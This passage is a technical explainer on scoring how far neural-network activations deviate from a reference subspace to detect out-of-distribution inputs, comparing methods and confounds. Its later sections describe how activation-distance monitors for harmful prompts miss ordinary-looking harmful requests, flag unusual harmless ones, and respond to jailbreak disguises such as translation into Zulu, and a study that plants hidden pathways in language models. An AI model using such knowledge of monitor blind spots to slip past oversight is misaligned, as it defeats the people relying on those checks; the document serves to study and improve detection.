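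OOD images still had longer residuals on average in nearly all of the paper's tests. Partial collapse therefore probably harms a residual score less than it harms a plain distance, where large movements inside the subspace can hide a small residual.

The severity of collapse also predicts detection poorly. Collapse was severe in the kidney tissue classifier and mild in the rock classifier. Yet when a Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of images from other domains, it wrongly flagged 3.7% of familiar tissue images and 46.5% of familiar rock photographs. The rock classifier had only about 1,200 training images, which may explain part of the difference.

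### Teacher-guided training

Yang, Kar and colleagues change the classifier's training to preserve the signal. They use DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model, as a "teacher" whose weights stay fixed.

1. Run the training images through the teacher and compute the mean activation for each class.
2. For each image, compute the residual of the teacher's activation from the subspace that the centred class means span.
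3. Train the classifier to predict the image's class and, through an extra output branch, the direction of this residual.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra branch.

Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the residual in step 2 is the same one that a manifold-deviation score uses when its reference comes from mean activations. Here it serves as a training target, because it holds whatever the teacher encodes about an image beyond the differences between class means. The training loss is

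cross-entropy + w(1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the predicted and actual residuals and w is a weight, set to 1.

The table shows the effect on a convolutional network, averaged over eight single-domain datasets. Each figure is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, so lower is better.

| Detector | Other domains, before | Other domains, after | Withheld classes, before | Withheld classes, after |
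|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |

The method nearly halves the error of the two best detectors on images from other domains. When the unfamiliar images come from withheld classes in the same domain, every detector still flags more than half of the familiar images as unfamiliar.

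A Mahalanobis detector on the teacher's own activations has error rates of 1.1% on other domains and 81.2% on withheld classes, the same contrast described earlier. Anyone who only needs to catch images from other domains, and can run a second model, would do better to use the teacher directly. The training method also helps little when the classifier starts from DINOv2 itself, where ViM's error rate on other domains fell only from 22.6% to 22.2%. Because the method requires retraining, it can't be used to monitor a finished model.

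### Empty regions and curved manifolds

A flat subspace has no holes or edges, so an input can lie in a gap between groups and still have a residual of zero. In the numerical example, this happens at the centre (1, 1, 1, 0), which is not the mean of any group. The Mahalanobis distance from the centre is also zero there. If the groups are tight, the distance to the nearest group mean would reveal the gap.

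Curvature makes this problem worse. If familiar activations lie on a circle, like the loop of weekday averages described earlier, a rank-2 subspace gives both the circle and its empty middle a score of zero. A rank-1 subspace is a line through the middle, so the middle still scores zero, while familiar activations on a circle of radius 1 have an average residual of 0.64. No choice of rank gives an unfamiliar activation in the middle a higher score than the familiar ones.

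Kernel PCA addresses this by first applying a non-linear function Φ to each activation. It then runs ordinary PCA on the results and uses the residual

‖(I − UUᵀ)(Φ(h) − μ)‖,

where U and μ now describe the transformed activations. A flat subspace after the transformation can correspond to a curved set before it. In practice one chooses a kernel, a function k(g, h) = Φ(g)ᵀΦ(h) that measures how similar two activations are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖g − h‖²) is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

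With (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) as the reference set and γ = 1, the middle of the circle has a similarity of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 to each reference point. After the transformation, the middle has a squared residual of 0.59 from the flat space through the four reference points, which have residuals of zero. A denser reference set would cover the rest of the circle.

The Gaussian kernel alone works badly on real activations. The 2024 version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore scales every activation to length 1 first, a step already known to help nearest-neighbour detectors. The 2025 version explains the benefit by noting that familiar and OOD activations often differ in length. This puts their averages far apart, so the familiar mean is a poor centre for OOD activations.

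Exact kernel PCA would need a matrix with an entry for every pair of training images, and ImageNet has 1.28 million of them. The 2024 version instead approximates Φ with 4,096 random cosine functions of the activation. Scoring an image takes about 0.09 milliseconds and 29 MiB of storage, compared with 16 milliseconds and 20 GiB for a nearest-neighbour search.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, this method had an average AUROC of 0.875 over four collections of OOD photographs. The energy score reached 0.862, nearest neighbours 0.850 and kernel PCA with only the length scaling 0.839. The advantage came mainly from Textures (0.981 compared with 0.860 for energy), and energy did slightly better on each of the other three collections. According to the 2024 version, its kernels were chosen by hand and needed careful tuning.

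Later comparisons are mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found kernel PCA among the best scores for moderately different images on vision transformers, but not on their main convolutional network. *CORE* tested the full method on five classifiers and reports an average AUROC of 0.799, a little below energy (0.806) and ViM (0.816). That comparison may be unfair to kernel PCA, because *CORE* fitted the detectors on only about 1% of the ImageNet training images and wrongly describes kernel PCA as a cosine similarity to class prototypes.

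Kernel PCA does not solve the colour problem either. In Anthony and colleagues' tests on pills and nuts, the AUROC of the version with only length scaling fell by 0.105 on average when the ink differed in colour from the object. Kernel PCA is worth testing on a new model, but there is no strong reason to expect it to beat simpler scores.

### Small deviations among ordinary residuals

The length of a residual can miss a large deviation in a single direction. Suppose familiar activations vary independently in 4,076 directions outside the subspace, with a variance of 1 in each. Their squared residual lengths average 4,076, with a standard deviation of about 90. An OOD input that deviates by 10 standard deviations in one of these directions adds only about 100 to the squared length. The AUROC is then about 0.78, although that direction alone would separate the two kinds of input almost perfectly.

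Unequal variances can make the score miss even more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the residual has two directions, with usual standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a new input deviates by 5 in the first and 1 in the second. Its squared residual length is 26, well below the average of about 100 for familiar inputs, even though its deviation in the second direction is ten times the usual spread.

*MaRS*, a method for medical images, divides each squared deviation by its usual variance:

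S = eᵀΣ⁻¹e = Σ (v_iᵀe)² / λ_i.

Here e is the residual, Σ (before the second equals sign) is the covariance matrix of familiar residuals, each v_i is a principal direction of that matrix, and λ_i is the variance along v_i. In the two-direction example, the new input scores 25/100 + 1/0.01 = 100.25, while familiar inputs average 2.

*MaRS* computes its residual with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct activations. An autoencoder can fit a curved manifold. The table shows AUROC on cell images, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions.

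| Score | Cells, new scanner | Cells, near-OOD | Cells, far-OOD | Children's X-rays | Other skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual | 0.921 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.573 | 0.850 |
| Autoencoder, plain length | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.509 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.926 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.572 | 0.853 |
| *MaRS* | 0.934 | 0.834 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.592 | 0.860 |

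Reweighting raised the autoencoder's average by 0.045. But the plain PCA residual was already better than the plain autoencoder, and *MaRS* beat the PCA residual by only 0.010. The comparison leaves out a reweighted PCA residual, which might have done as well as *MaRS* without an autoencoder.

*MaRS* also measures where OOD images deviate. Relative to familiar images, their squared residuals were 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. The test used cell images from a far-OOD collection, and even the plain autoencoder detected far-OOD images almost perfectly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the harder cases, where reweighting matters most.

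Reweighting requires many familiar inputs to estimate small variances accurately. The Marchenko–Pastur law from the section on rank predicts that if 4,096 directions have equal variance, the smallest estimates from a sample of 16,384 activations will be a quarter of the true variance. Deviations in those directions would then count up to four times as much as they should.

### The direction of the residual

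Two residuals of the same length can point in different directions, and *CORE* uses this difference. It starts from the classifier's vector w for the predicted class and removes the part of the activation z that lies along it:

z⊥ = z − (wᵀz / ‖w‖²) w.

This leaves z⊥ with d − 1 dimensions, far more than the residual from a typical reference subspace, so z⊥ still contains most of what distinguishes the classes. For each class, *CORE* averages z⊥ over a few training images and scales the result to length 1. The score for a new image is the cosine between its z⊥ and the average direction for its predicted class. A low cosine suggests that the image is OOD.

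For example, let w be (1, 0, 0) and let the usual direction be (0, 1, 0). The activations (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2) have the same logit for the predicted class and the same residual length of 2. The cosines between their residuals and the usual direction are 1 and 0, so only the second looks unfamiliar.

*CORE* then puts the cosine and energy scores on a common scale and adds them. Across five image classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.813 for the cosine alone, 0.806 for energy alone and 0.849 for the two together. The best competing method, a Mahalanobis distance on activations scaled to equal length, reached 0.836. The cosine alone did better than energy on the three ImageNet classifiers but worse on the two CIFAR-100 classifiers. On ImageNet, using all the training images instead of about 13 per class improved AUROC by less than 0.01.

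*CORE* attributes the gain to the right angle between z⊥ and w, which it says makes the two scores fail roughly independently. A right angle doesn't guarantee independence, because perpendicular parts of an activation can still vary together, and energy also depends on the vectors of all the other classes. In the two cases examined, the scores were correlated at 0.30 and 0.40, so they were not independent, but the correlations were low enough for each score to catch some images the other misses.

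The cosine is weakest when the unfamiliar classes closely resemble the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the combined score reached 0.774 on one classifier, while energy alone reached 0.792.

*CORE*'s average direction cannot be used with a subspace fitted to group means at rank K − 1. That subspace passes through every group mean, so the residuals within each group average to zero and there is no average direction to compare with. At a lower rank, some groups would have a non-zero average residual, but its direction would depend on which differences between groups the subspace left out.

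## When does a high score mislead?

A high score means that an activation lies farther from the reference subspace than the activations of familiar inputs usually do. It doesn't by itself show that the input comes from an unfamiliar population, that the model will fail on it, or that it is harmful, although people often draw these conclusions. None of the three implies another. For example, a chess problem sent to a contract-law assistant is unfamiliar but harmless, and the model may well solve it. A request for a clause that cheats a tenant is harmful, but its activation may resemble those of ordinary contract questions.

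### Long and short activations

Doubling a centred activation doubles its absolute score but leaves its relative score unchanged, so the two scores can mislead in different ways. Suppose a familiar activation lies 20 units from the centre and has a relative score of 0.3, while an unfamiliar one lies 10 units away and has a relative score of 0.9. Their squared residuals are 120 and 90, so the absolute score is higher for the familiar input. The relative score ranks this pair correctly, but it would miss an unfamiliar input whose activation is five times as long as usual and points in an ordinary direction.

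Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, showed how much activation length can affect a related score, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. On the vision transformer SwinV2-B, scores rose with activation length, whether or not the images were familiar. Many OOD images had fairly short activations, so they got low scores. The detector's FPR95 on NINCO, a hand-checked collection of OOD photographs, was 58.2% with this model and 31.3% with another transformer whose activations varied less in length.

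Müller and Hein also found that artificially lengthening an OOD image's activations made it easier to detect, and shortening them made it harder. Plain black or single-colour images often escape detection because they give the network little to respond to and so produce short activations.

*Mahalanobis++* addresses this by scaling every activation to length 1 before fitting the means and variances. This differs slightly from the relative score, which divides by the distance from the centre instead of the distance from the origin. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet classifiers. However, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that full normalisation is not always best. They replace an activation z with z / ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, β = 1 gives it length 1, and β = 0.5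 turns lengths of 4 and 16 into 2 and 4. They choose β for each model from familiar data alone, using the local intrinsic dimension and how quickly within-class variance declines from one principal direction to the next. The table shows FPR95, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Model | Unchanged | Length 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CLIP model | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| One ViT | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
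| A larger ViT | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Average over 12 models | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

Scaling to length 1 helped on ten of the twelve models and hurt on the two ViTs in the table. The average gain is small.

Janiak and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into the squared length of the deviation and a "stretch" factor, which is large when the deviation points in directions where familiar activations vary little. For a manifold-deviation score, the corresponding factor is the relative score. On familiar inputs, long deviations usually had a small stretch, so the two factors partly cancelled out. Normalising disturbs this balance, which may be why it worsens detection on some models. It is worth testing how well ‖h − μ‖ alone separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs before trusting either form of the score.

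### Position, prompt length and very large coordinates

In language models, an activation also depends on where in the prompt it comes from. In the small transformers that Yan and colleagues trained, the activation at position t is approximately

h ≈ μ_t + θ + ν,

where μ_t is the average activation at that position, θ depends only on the task and ν only on the current token. Suppose that someone fits a reference at position 50 and applies it at position 200. Every centred activation then contains the difference μ₂₀₀ − μ₅₀, and a subspace fitted to task means has no reason to include it. The score rises for all inputs, including those from familiar tasks. A change of final token has the same effect through ν.

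Prompt length can affect the score even when the final tokens match. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements that suit one of three personas, each list followed by the same closing line. They averaged activations after 128 statements to get one mean per persona, and the three means span a plane. For other lists, they subtracted the average activation for lists of the same length and measured how much of the remainder lay in this plane. These measurements correspond to the following relative scores for one of the personas.

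| Statements in the list | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The reference included the persona throughout, so a short list of familiar statements scores as far more unusual than a long one. A threshold calibrated on long prompts would flag many short prompts.

A few coordinates can also dominate the score. In many language models, a handful of coordinates have massive activations, which are values hundreds of times larger than the rest, mainly at the first token and at some punctuation marks. Suppose one coordinate is always 300 at the token used to fit the reference, and the other 4,095 coordinates have centred values of about 1. Centring removes the 300, so the absolute score is at most about 64. If a new activation comes from a token where this coordinate is 0, the coordinate's centred value is −300. The group means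 do not differ in this coordinate, so the reference subspace leaves it out, and the absolute score rises to about 307 whatever the prompt is about.

The opposite error occurs if the coordinate varies between groups and so becomes part of the subspace. A centred value of 300 then lengthens the activation but not the residual. If everything else is residual, the relative score falls from nearly 1 to 4,095 / 94,095, or about 0.04.

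Gemma-3-4B shows a milder form of this. Its activations all have a large component in the same direction, regardless of the input. In each of twelve models, Yan and colleagues fitted a subspace to the mean activations for twelve word tasks, then projected activations from ordinary prose, which contains no task, onto it. The subspace accounted for 38% of the prose activations in Gemma-3-4B and almost none in the other eleven models. A relative score would therefore rate the same text as much less unusual in Gemma-3-4B than in the other models.

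### Datasets that a detector learns to recognise

An input can also get a high score because it comes from a different dataset, even if it contains nothing new. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how much this inflates published results for detectors tuned on OOD examples.

They needed a baseline that uses no OOD data and no tuned constants. Their baseline, VarRatio, scales each activation to length 1 and then rescales the space so that within-class variation is equal in all directions. With d₁ to d_C as the squared distances from the activation to the C class means, the score is

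ln(min d_c) − ln(Var d_c).

A familiar image lies close to one class mean and much farther from most others. Its smallest distance is therefore low and the variance of its distances is high, which gives a low score.

VarRatio has a close connection to the manifold-deviation score. Split the centred activation into a part u inside the subspace that the centred class means span and a perpendicular part w, which is the residual. If v_c is the centred mean of class c, then

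d_c = ‖u − v_c‖² + ‖w‖².

The residual adds the same amount to every distance, so it raises the minimum but doesn't change the variance. In the worked example, without the scaling, the squared distances for the test input (2, 2, 2, 1) are 5 + 2, 5 + 2 and 8 + 2. Their minimum is 7 and their variance is 2, so VarRatio is ln 3.5, or 1.25. If the fourth coordinate rises from 1 to 3, the squared residual grows from 2 to 10. The minimum is then 15 and the variance is still 2, so VarRatio rises to 2.01.

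On ImageNet, the 1,000 class means can span up to 999 dimensions. Four of the eleven classifiers that Lee and Kang tested have activations with at most 768 coordinates, so nothing lies outside the span of the class means and a full-rank residual score would be zero for every image. On two others, 1,049 dimensions lie outside the span. VarRatio behaved similarly on all of them, so its accuracy does not seem to depend on the residual.

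Lee and Kang then fitted detectors on OOD examples and evaluated each in two ways. In the usual test, they fitted the detector on half of an OOD dataset and evaluated it on the other half. In their stricter test, they fitted it only on OOD datasets other than the one used for evaluation. The table gives average AUROC for VarRatio and two linear detectors.

| Input to the fit | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, strict | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, strict |
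|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| The whole activation | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting to the whole activation appears to improve AUROC by 0.137 over VarRatio. On a dataset not used in the fit, it lowers AUROC by 0.061, because the fit had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets.

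The gap between the usual and strict results depended on whether the detector could tell which classes an image resembled. Lee and Kang showed this by giving it the distances to all class means, either in their original order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the information about which class each one belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.083 with unsorted distances and 0.031 with sorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 with unsorted distances and 0.068 with sorted ones. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary measures and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the strict result on ImageNet changed by less than 0.004.

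They also derived a formula for the gap. Let Δ be the shift from the average familiar activation to the average activation of one OOD dataset, measured relative to the usual spread, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. A linear detector fitted to the other datasets loses

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

of the separation it could have achieved. The cosine averaged 0.42 for inputs that reveal class identity and 0.91 for those that do not. For a shift of length 3, the losses would be 1.74 and 0.27. Across 274 combinations of input and classifier, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

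Li and colleagues had found a similar problem with principal components. On one vision transformer, the components that were best for detecting one OOD dataset made a Mahalanobis detector worse at detecting others.

A manifold-deviation score fitted only to familiar inputs cannot learn to recognise an OOD dataset. In Lee and Kang's tests, choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset also did not inflate the results. Tuning only the rank may therefore be fairly safe, though they did not test this. Using OOD examples to choose individual directions is much riskier. If all the familiar inputs come from one dataset, the score may also respond to anything that sets that dataset apart, such as its formatting or photographic style.

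### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in other datasets besides Places and Textures. These objects appeared in 57.0% of the images they inspected in Species and 20.2% in ImageNet-O, but only 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plant photographs. Some overlaps came from the categories themselves. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Others were accidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

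Good detectors look worse than they are when test images labeled out-of-distribution contain familiar objects. In the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained a familiar object. Removing such images cut FPR95 by more than half in some cases. It also changed how methods compared, because it improved the results of a Mahalanobis detector more than those of a score based on the largest softmax probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a dataset of 5,879 images that they checked individually.

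The residual alone got its best result in the original ViM experiments, an AUROC of 0.977, on a version of Textures that leaves out four overlapping categories. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about 20% of the images in that version still show familiar objects. If those images had scored like ordinary familiar ones, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, so many of them must have had unusually large residuals. The residual was probably responding to the style of the photographs, which are mostly close-ups of patterns, at least as much as to new kinds of object.

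### Unfamiliar tasks that a model does well

A model may handle even a truly unfamiliar input competently. Yan and colleagues give the clearest evidence, from small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model predicts the next roll. Three dice produce 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 other dice produce the remaining 10%. The other two experiments use linear regression from examples and Markov chains, in which each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol.

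The mean activations for the three common tasks define a plane, which serves as the reference subspace. The model was then tested on novel tasks, such as a die with probabilities that never occurred in training.

A model trained with few rare dice treated a novel die as a mixture of the common ones, and its activations stayed partly within the plane. A model trained with many rare dice learned to estimate a die's probabilities from its rolls so far. It predicted novel dice well even though its activations for them were nearly perpendicular to the plane, so a relative score would have been close to 1.

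This has a geometric explanation. The probabilities of a six-sided die have five degrees of freedom, but a position in the plane has only two. Yan and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions are a smooth function of its activations and have many more degrees of freedom than the task subspace, the activations must leave the subspace for the predictions to be accurate. Good performance on novel tasks then requires a large deviation.

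Small subspaces can be nearly perpendicular by chance, so Yan and colleagues compared the subspaces they studied with random ones. In the Markov-chain model, they searched for the two directions that most affected predictions on novel tasks and measured their overlap with the task subspace (the average squared cosine of the principal angles). In layers 2 to 5, the overlap was 0.004–0.025, within the range of about 0.002–0.043 for most random subspaces. Early in training, however, the overlap at one middle layer was 0.08–0.14, five to nine times the chance value. It fell to chance level as the model learned to handle novel tasks, so training produced the separation.

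Interventions provide stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues used the rare training tasks to find two to six directions, all perpendicular to the task subspace, whose suppression damaged predictions the most. They then suppressed either these directions or the task subspace in new sequences. The table shows the damage in the middle layers as a share of the improvement the model normally gets from context.

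| Experiment | Task subspace, common tasks | Task subspace, novel tasks | Perpendicular directions, common tasks | Perpendicular directions, novel tasks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |

Suppressing the perpendicular directions destroyed most of the model's ability to learn novel tasks from context but barely affected its performance on the common tasks. The intervention subtracted more than the full component along the chosen directions, so removing exactly that component might do less damage. The clean separation also does not hold in the last layers.

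Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained language models, though they did not intervene to test what the residual does. They gave twelve models of up to 8 billion parameters twenty examples of a word task, which was either familiar, such as translating into French, or novel and odd, such as writing a word twice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace of task means accounted for 59% of the variation on familiar tasks but only 11% on novel ones. The model still doubled words correctly 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the familiar task of giving antonyms.

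A low score can also mislead, because a model can fail on an input with ordinary activations. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. None of its labels was correct for a dog, but its activations for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

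### Does a larger deviation mean a different computation?

Even if a large deviation does not mean that the model will fail, it might show that the model is working abnormally. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this idea for interventions, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation to see how the output changes. Such an intervention may produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never uses on normal inputs.

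To detect when an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism, Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could switch on when an intervention pushed later layers out of their normal range. The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject in one task, and between "he" and "she" in the other. Liu and Chen attributed a success to the wrong mechanism if the intervention gave the expected answer only while the planted pathway was active.

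One of Liu and Chen's scores, a local version of the manifold-deviation score, fits a flat space to the 30 normal activations nearest to the altered one and measures the residual. Among successful interventions, its AUROC for detecting the wrong mechanism was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. An AUROC below 0.5 means that successes through the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that triggering a planted pathway often took a smaller push than changing the answer through the normal mechanism.

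The local residual also raised false alarms. In a smaller artificial network, a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful deviations also flagged 93% of deviations in directions that don't affect later layers.

Their alternative reruns the model while keeping each later neuron within the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal, AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

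Without planted pathways, the length of the local residual was a poor guide to its downstream effect, with correlations ranging only from −0.15 to 0.21. Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception. In that model, some interventions restricted to unusual directions seemed to rely on abnormal downstream activity, and their residuals were 2.5 to 7 times as long as those of ordinary interventions at the same place. All these results concern altered activations, so they do not show how often a natural input with a large residual triggers an unusual computation.

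### Unusual requests and harmful requests

Some detectors treat distance from harmless examples as a measure of harm. *SALLIE* (2026) says that one of these, HiddenDetect, scores harmfulness by how far an input's activations deviate from benign reference points. This works only if harmful requests deviate more from those points than harmless ones do.

Harmless requests that are unusual, such as a recipe in Icelandic or a pasted error log, may lie far from a reference set of tidy English instructions and so score high. *Beyond AUROC* measured a related effect with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and malicious examples. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

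Harmful requests can also look ordinary. A nurse and someone planning a poisoning may use the same words to ask a short, polite question about a medicine's dosage. A score computed from the prompt alone is then the same for both. Even if the wording differs, a reference set with many medical questions may well include the directions in which the harmful question varies, so that its score is low.

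Distance from harmless prompts can detect some jailbreaks because attackers often disguise their requests in ways that make them unusual. But the detector may then be responding to the disguise. *Beyond AUROC* includes translation into Zulu among its twelve kinds of attack, and a harmless question in Zulu would probably also score high. The paper also found that labels in two standard collections did not reliably identify actionable harm, so it treats its detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not of harmful outputs prevented.

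### Controls

Matching length and format removes the simplest confounds. Familiar and unfamiliar prompts should use the same template, end with the same token and have similar token counts. Where lengths must vary, one can subtract a separate mean for each range of lengths, as Yan and colleagues did for their persona lists, and set a separate threshold for each range. Subtracting the mean is not enough, because relative scores in the persona results still fell steeply as the lists grew. It also helps to report both forms of the score alongside the AUROC of ‖h − μ‖ and of prompt length alone. If prompt length separates the two sets as well as the residual does, the residual adds little.

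To test whether the score responds to dataset identity, one can fit the reference on some familiar datasets and score inputs from another that was left out. For a chat assistant, this might mean fitting on curated instructions and testing on harmless requests from real users. If those requests score as high as the supposed OOD inputs, the detector has found a difference between datasets, much like the detectors that relied on the names Alice and Bob. The OOD side needs several datasets too. When Lee and Kang fitted detectors on unsorted class distances from four OOD datasets instead of one, the gap between usual and strict results on ImageNet shrank from 0.137 to 0.083 but did not close.

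To test whether the residual affects the output, one can replace it and rerun the later layers. If f is the residual of a familiar input at the same position, the altered activation is

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ) + f.

This intervention keeps the part of the activation inside the reference subspace and replaces the residual, which is the part outside it. The replacement, f, is scaled to the length of the original residual so that the swap doesn't mainly change its size. Swapping residuals between pairs of familiar inputs gives a baseline, because residuals also carry ordinary within-group variation, and replacing them may change the output even when neither input is unusual.

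If the output changes no more than in this baseline, the unusual residual probably has little influence on the answer. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the residual was probably helping the model, as in the task experiments. If a wrong answer becomes right, the residual may have contributed to the failure. The swap may create an activation that no prompt produces, so it is worth repeating it with many familiar residuals and checking that the later layers stay within their normal range.
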